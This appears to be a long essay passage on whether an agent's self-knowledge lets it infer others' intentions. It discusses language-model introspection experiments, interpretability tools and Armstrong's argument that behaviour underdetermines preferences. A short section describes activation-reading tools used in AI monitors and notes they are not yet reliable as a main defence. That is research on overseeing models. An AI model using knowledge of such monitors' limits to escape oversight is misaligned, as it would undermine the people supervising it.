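The temperature reports and the predicted labels provide no good evidence of privileged access, because outsiders can match them. Detection of injected thoughts is better evidence, because in some settings it exceeds the models' general tendency to say yes, and the text gives no clue to the injection. But open-weight models detect little more than that something is unusual. The experiment with planted words is more promising because the effect depended on which concept Lindsey injected, though a planned word is a very simple kind of intention.

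Models that Binder and colleagues trained to predict their own behavior, and models that Plunkett and colleagues trained to report their decision weights, also have some claim to privileged access. Singh and colleagues accept that a model that predicts its answer by simulating it uses information an outsider could not get from the prompt alone. They accept the same for decision weights if the outsider sees only one conversation. An outsider who watched the model make many choices could estimate the weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did to check its reports. Neither result shows second-order computation, because the models could be simulating themselves or recalling stored facts.

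Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the network for a shared cause of reports and choices, which provides a different kind of evidence. They also extended part of this work from the Qwen models to two Gemma 4 models. Only the larger, with 31 billion parameters, reported its trained preferences accurately, and it too stored them in relatively early layers. This supports the idea that where a preference is stored matters for reporting it, but it does not show that the model represents the preference as its own.

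An observer who interprets others from its own case needs self-reports that identify the right preference and change when the preference does. It may not need second-order computation, in which it represents its own states, just as a thermometer gives useful readings without representing itself. The lack of content in the injection reports is therefore a greater obstacle to inferring intent than the lack of proof that models represent their own states.

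### Reading the process from outside

Researchers can also read a model's activations directly instead of relying on its self-reports. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading activations has become more urgent because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

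One such tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It does this by measuring how small changes in a layer's activity affect later computation, averaged over many positions in text. Some positions contribute mostly noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

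Other tools translate activations into sentences. Researchers can copy activations from one conversation into another, where the prompt asks the model to summarise a message, or they can train a model to answer questions about activations. A model may be better at interpreting its own activations than another model's. Singh and colleagues do not regard this advantage as evidence of introspection, because a model works in its own internal format. Anyone with access to the network could also run a second copy as the interpreter, so the first copy would have no privileged access to what its activations mean.

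Anthropic's interpretability team finds that translating a model's internal activity into text is feasible, and the company already uses such tools in its monitors. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Even a correct reading of a model's activations may not explain its decision. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution researchers to consider what they can conclude from finding information in a network. If a tool finds the concept of rent in a model's activations as it takes the £50, the model may have taken the money to pay the rent, or it may have represented the rent without being influenced by it. Researchers can test this by suppressing that pattern and checking whether the model still takes the £50.

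## Would accurate self-knowledge remove the assumptions needed to infer intent?

If researchers suppress a language model's internal pattern for rent and the model stops taking the £50, they have shown that the pattern influenced the choice. They have not shown whether the model wanted to pay the rent or the mention of money merely set off an association with bills.

Even an agent with accurate self-knowledge faces the question of which of its own inner states are wants and which are errors. If it already knows the answer, it needs no further assumption about itself, but only because something has already distinguished the two. If it knows only what it does and what happens inside it, it still has to distinguish them.

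The argument that self-knowledge leaves assumptions in place has four steps:

1. An agent's own behaviour, real or imagined, fits as many pairs of planner and reward function as anyone else's.
2. An agent that knows itself only by interpreting its behaviour therefore needs a normative assumption to choose between those pairs.
3. An agent that observes its inner states directly has more evidence, but it still needs a rule for which of them count as wants.
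4. To apply the result to someone else, it must also assume that the other agent resembles it in the relevant respects.

The theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* establishes the first step because it also applies to an observer's own behaviour. The other steps depend on how agents know themselves.

### If people interpret themselves

According to self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s, people learn their own attitudes partly as an outsider would, from their behavior and its circumstances. If the worker notices that she always takes cash on the spot, she may conclude that she likes having money in hand. As Greenwald (1975) explains, Bem's theory applies only to the extent that a person's internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable".

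Carruthers goes further, arguing in *How we know our own minds* (2009) that the faculty that interprets other people is also the only route to one's own attitudes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Opacity of Mind* traces the idea to Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that people find out about themselves, in principle, in the same ways as they find out about others. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (Carruthers, 2011) allows one difference, that people can also interpret their own inner speech and mental images.

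His main example is a type of experiment in which students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of one. The researchers lead some students to think they have little choice and others to think they have volunteered, for instance by having them sign a statement that they are taking part freely. The volunteers later report weaker opposition to the rise, or even support for it, although their essays are typically no more persuasive than those of the other students. The students who felt they had little choice report no change.

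Bem would say the volunteers work out what someone who freely wrote such an essay must believe. Carruthers thinks they feel bad about having freely argued for something harmful. He thinks that when they see the questionnaire, they try out possible answers and give the one that feels right, which it does because it makes the essay seem less bad. Two findings support his explanation. People who argue honestly for their own view also change what they report if they come to believe their essay will do harm. If the researchers first ask how important the issue is, students who rated it important weeks earlier call it unimportant, then report as much opposition as before. Neither finding is easy to explain as an inference from what the essay said.

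Carruthers argues that students who could directly observe their opposition would know they were lying, and so would feel worse. But the experiments show only that people can be wrong about attitudes they should find easy to report. Goldman, Nichols and Stich accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, but hold that at other times they know their minds directly. Carruthers replies that nobody has explained when people do one rather than the other.

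If Bem or Carruthers is right about these students, their own case is a poor guide to anyone else. Suppose a volunteer reads a classmate's essay in favour of higher fees. She thinks she meant what she wrote, so she concludes her classmate did too. On Bem's account, she learned what she thinks by assuming that people mean what they freely write, so her own case gives no further support for that assumption. On Carruthers's account, she has also overlooked her wish to feel better, and will probably overlook the same wish in her classmate.

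People do not feel that they are interpreting their own minds. *How we know our minds* compares this to how expertise can make a conclusion feel like something one simply sees, as when an experienced doctor recognises an illness that a student has to work out. The comparison rests on the finding that young children make much the same errors about their own minds as about other people's. Carruthers suggests that the faculty for reading minds has a built-in rule that anyone who thinks she is in a certain mental state is in it. The rule saves effort when interpreting others, but when people apply it to themselves, it keeps them from considering that they might be wrong.

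### Where does self-interpretation stop?

In a reply to Carruthers's essay, a commentator asks how self-interpretation could begin. If I say to myself, "University fees should not be raised," I can conclude that I believe this only if I have some reason to think that I usually believe what I say to myself. I could look for that reason in past cases, but I would need to know what I believed then by some means other than inner speech. Interpretation would therefore depend on the direct access it was supposed to replace.

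Carruthers can answer that the mind applies the rule automatically, and that a rule can work well even if nobody has checked it. The regress then ends in an assumption that people rely on without justification.

For wants, such a rule might be that if I feel drawn to something and say that I want it, I do want it. I can't confirm this by comparing what I said with a list of what I truly wanted, because I would need another rule to make the list. Direct access doesn't clearly avoid the problem, because an inner sense that sorted some states under "want" and others under "impulse" would also depend on a rule that I couldn't independently check.

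### An agent that knows only its behaviour

Imagine an agent that would make the same choices as the worker. It has a complete record of what it has done and would do, but it cannot observe its own inner workings. It can use this record to predict what she will do.

But its record fits both impatience and a sincere wish to be paid on the day of the offer. If it prefers the simplest account, it may well conclude that it has always wanted whatever it did, and assume the same of the worker. It would then never offer to look after her £50, because it would not consider that she might have given in to temptation.

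### An agent that can see inside itself

The theorem is about behaviour alone, so an agent that could inspect all its inner states would have evidence that the theorem does not cover. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than even a full description of how the person would behave. Inner states could supply some of what is missing. For example, an agent that watched itself compare the two sums could reject the account on which it wants nothing and merely produces actions, which no record of its behaviour could rule out.

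The agent could not settle whether it is impatient by inspecting itself. Suppose it finds a signal that surges whenever money is available immediately and tips its choice towards the £50. It knows what causes the signal and exactly how strong it is. It could still describe the signal either as a desire for immediate money or as an impulse that stops it getting the larger sum it wants, because both descriptions fit everything it has observed.

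Armstrong has made a more general version of this point with a diagram of an agent's parts, labelled as its beliefs, its preferences and the part that selects actions. If one erases the labels, the connections between the parts do not determine where each label belongs, because "beliefs" and "preferences" can be swapped. Further assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, narrow the possibilities. That assumption is plausible but has exceptions, since a hungry person's desire for lunch is gone within the hour, whereas her belief that Paris is in France may last for life.

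The agent could also ask which of its states it would keep on reflection. If it would gladly switch off the surge, that seems a good reason to call it an impulse. But this test depends on the assumption that agents want what they endorse on reflection, and other tests give different answers. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers someone who has never taken heroin but would be happy and behave as if he wanted it once he tried it. If the test is what he would want after trying it, he is making a mistake by avoiding heroin.

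Some philosophers who believe in direct access separate these tasks. *Reading One's Own Mind* distinguishes detecting a mental state from reasoning about it, and proposes that people use different mechanisms for the two in their own case. The worker might detect that she felt a strong pull towards the cash, but she would still have to reason about whether giving in to it was a lapse. The people who accurately reported their decision weights when choosing homes were in a similar position, because a person can know how much an attribute counted without knowing whether it counted for too much.

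### An agent with an explicit reward signal

An agent may not be able to learn what it wants by reading the reward function its designers wrote down, because the signal that trained it may differ from what it wants now.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point in training for every parcel it puts on a green shelf, which stays by the window throughout. After training, the designers switch off the points and move the shelf. The robot carries its next parcel to the window. It may have learned to want parcels by the window, or it may want them on the green shelf but go to the window out of habit. Its reward history is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because both kinds of robot would have earned the same points.

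Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind*, consider whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by looking at their internal representations and dispositions to act. Similar tests could help with the robot. If it represents the window as a destination, finds new routes there when the usual one is blocked, and ignores the green shelf when passing it, most people would say it wants parcels by the window. This standard is sensible, but it did not come from the robot's reward history.

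People's goals also differ from what evolution selected for. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but many people want no children. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* therefore objects to working out what people want by explaining their biases as efficient solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. Doing so would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

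Other programs consult a reward function every time they choose. Their designers have decided what counts as a want, and the program can read that decision. Even so, the worker's problem can return. Suppose a program is choosing between £50 now and £60 in a month. Its reward function values them at 50 and 60, but a separate line of code takes a fifth off anything a month away. The £60 then counts for 48, so the program takes the £50. A programmer could delete that line and enter 48 in the reward function as the value of £60 in a month. The program would make the same choice, but it would now look like an agent that wants delayed money less, not one that is impatient. Some designers consider discounting part of the goal, while others include it only because it makes learning easier.

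### Is the other agent similar in the right way?

An agent that knew what it wanted would still need to know whether its own case applies to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a definition of simulation that requires one mental state to resemble another "in some significant respects", such as its role in the mind, its content, how it feels or its basis in the brain. For an observer to infer another agent's intent from its own case, the two must want similar things, or differ in ways the observer can allow for, and their wants must lead to actions in similar ways.

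The easiest evidence to collect is whether the onlooker and the worker make the same choices. If they have agreed on dozens of different offers, he can reasonably expect her to choose as he would on the next one. But the two versions of the program also agree on every offer, although one appears impatient and the other does not. Matching choices are therefore better evidence of what someone will do than of what she wants.

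An experiment can provide better evidence. Suppose that a week before the employer makes the offer, the onlooker and the worker can each choose to have the £50 option removed. Someone who wants the larger sum but expects to give in to temptation has a reason to remove it, while someone who sincerely values being paid on the day has a reason to keep it. If the onlooker and the worker both remove it, they are probably alike in a respect that matters. This assumes that people show what they want better in advance than on the spot, which many people would grant.

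A shared origin is also evidence that two agents are alike. Two copies of one language model, given the same prompt, have the same planner and the same wants, whatever those are. People share an evolutionary history and often a similar upbringing, so they are likely to resemble each other, but they can still have the differences in patience that mislead the onlooker. An observer who can inspect both agents can check whether the same inner states produce their choices.

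The table shows how the assumptions behind an inference about the worker would change if an onlooker knew his own behaviour and inner states completely.

| Assumption | What self-knowledge does to it |
|---|---|
| How strongly delay and chance affect his choices | Removes it, because he can measure both in himself |
| That he compares outcomes instead of following a fixed list of responses | Removes it, because he can see the comparison |
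| That his impatience is an error and not a want | Moves it, because he must now classify an inner state instead of a pattern of behaviour |
| That the worker chooses as he does | Leaves it in place but makes it easier to test, because he knows exactly what to compare |
| That the same inner states produce her choices | Makes it testable, but only if he can also inspect her |
| That a state which counts as an error in him counts as one in her | Leaves it in place, even if the two states are identical |

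Most of the difficulty is in the third row. The last row matters least in practice, because anyone who judges two identical agents differently has to explain why.

### Borrowing people's own judgements

Armstrong's later work looks for the missing assumptions in the way people already understand each other. *Is my result wrong* takes up an obvious objection to the theorem: people work out each other's wants from behaviour every day, and the people concerned often agree with the result. Armstrong's answer is that humans share an "empathy module", E, which estimates what someone wants. Let h be the history of Kay's behaviour, and let ȟ be her own inner view of the same history, including her deliberations. If Harry and Jo both observe her, then

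E_Harry(h) ≈ E_Jo(h) ≈ E_Kay(ȟ)

Harry, Jo and Kay herself reach roughly the same conclusion about Kay. On this account, she has privileged access, but it only gives her better material. She sorts that material into wants and lapses using much the same module as Harry and Jo, and the normative assumptions are built into the module.

If that is right, Kay's agreement with Harry is weaker evidence than it seems, because they would agree even if their modules misclassified the same states in the same way. Armstrong similarly suggests that people successfully predict each other because a prediction module evolved alongside the empathy module and uses its results.

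A program has no such module, so its designers would have to supply the assumptions. One of Armstrong's several proposals is to define wants by the comparisons people make in their own minds, such as wishing to be rich instead of poor, and to elicit these comparisons with short hypothetical questions. He acknowledges that this is a normative assumption, since nothing forces anyone to define wants that way. Introspection would help because the method needs accurate reports of the comparisons. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* had already warned against simply accepting people's self-assessments. People judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and they are partly blind to their own biases.

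*Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a program which understood human concepts might only need to be told to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. A commenter asked whether this would produce the right assumptions. The reply was that it would not, but would come closer than other approaches and might work with refinement.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) starts from a different assumption, arguing that human values have a rational structure and that a program could therefore infer some of a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. If the worker wants to stay in her flat and knows that tenants who miss their rent lose their homes, she has a reason to want to pay it. An observer could then infer more from a few known wants, including his own, but he would still need to establish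 those few. This approach also assumes that the person's values fit together rationally, which is doubtful in the cases where wants are hardest to identify.

A program that learns from people's comparisons must assume some model of how people make them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether researchers can influence people to express their preferences in the way the model assumes. Success would make an assumption about the planner more accurate without improving people's self-knowledge. It would not show that they had made comparisons that way before.

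### Is a shared assumption good enough?

If nearly everyone agrees that grabbing £50 can be a lapse, complaining that nobody can prove it may seem pedantic. Armstrong largely accepts this point when people are judging other people. He writes in *Is my result wrong* that the theorem and the objection to it are both correct, because people share the assumptions that the theorem shows they need.

Armstrong expects trouble where people or agents don't share the usual assumptions. Empathy works in typical situations, but it may fail for people who have altered their own minds, or for artificial agents. It also differs somewhat between people and cultures. Programmers may not notice how much they rely on it. Armstrong describes a team building a detector for clickbait, defined as articles that people are likely to click on but would not really want to read. The team collects examples and adjusts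 the program until its results look right. At every stage the programmers are judging what readers really want, though it may feel like ordinary debugging. Their judgements are probably fine for readers like themselves but less reliable for others.

A second problem is that an assumption about what someone wants can be useful for predicting their behavior but harmful when used to help them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* draws a comparison with a physical theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. This theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's, so no observation could tell the two apart, and an engineer could use either. Two accounts of a person's wants can also make the same predictions, but it matters a great deal which one a helper acts on. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may want the coffee, or may want to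 give it up and be unable to. Both accounts predict another cup tomorrow, but a helper who believed the first would buy more coffee, while one who believed the second would hide it.

Accurate predictions therefore cannot show that an assumption about what people want is good enough for helping them. A friend who offers to look after the worker's £50 will at least find out whether she is grateful or annoyed, and most people would give this new evidence a lot of weight. But to count her gratitude as evidence of what she wanted, the friend must assume that it is not also a lapse.

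### Is there a fact about intent to miss?

Some philosophers doubt that a person always has one true intention, though the argument so far may suggest that the worker had one and that observers lack the means to find it. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On the realist view, whether someone has a certain belief is like whether she has a certain virus, an objective matter inside her that observers can only guess at. On the interpretationist view, it is more like whether she has style or talent.

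The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an interpreter must follow a principle of charity, which roughly means treating the other person as mostly rational and as having mostly true beliefs. Charity excludes some of the absurd accounts that simplicity cannot, such as one in which a person loathes everything she pursues, because she would not count as mostly rational. But as the philosopher Piers Rawling explains, Davidson thought that such constraints still allow many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* adds that on this view no objective criterion can decide between them. Charity would not settle the worker's case, since a mostly rational person can want to be paid today or occasionally give in to temptation.

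Armstrong takes a similar position in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019). He argues that a statement about what an agent prefers is an interpretation people choose for some purpose, and that it seems like a plain fact only because humans instinctively interpret each other in much the same way. A superintelligent AI could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and in his view "it would not be wrong". Dennett recommends treating something as a rational agent to predict it, whereas Armstrong wants to know what people prefer so that someone can satisfy those preferences. Armstrong points out that an interpretation that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other.

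Interpretationists can hold that some interpretations are wrong. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, and notes that some critics find these obviously real while others find them obviously useful fictions. A ship's centre of gravity is not one of its parts, but if an engineer gets its position wrong, the ship may capsize. If intentions are similar, an observer can be badly wrong about what the worker intends even though no inner state of hers is identical to her intention.

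For a realist, the rule that sorts the worker's inner states into wants and errors could be wrong even if everyone shared it, and better access to those states might expose the mistake. For an interpretationist, her inner states are further evidence that a good interpretation has to fit. She has more of that evidence than an onlooker, but if two interpretations fit all of it equally well, she cannot find out which is correct by looking more closely at herself.
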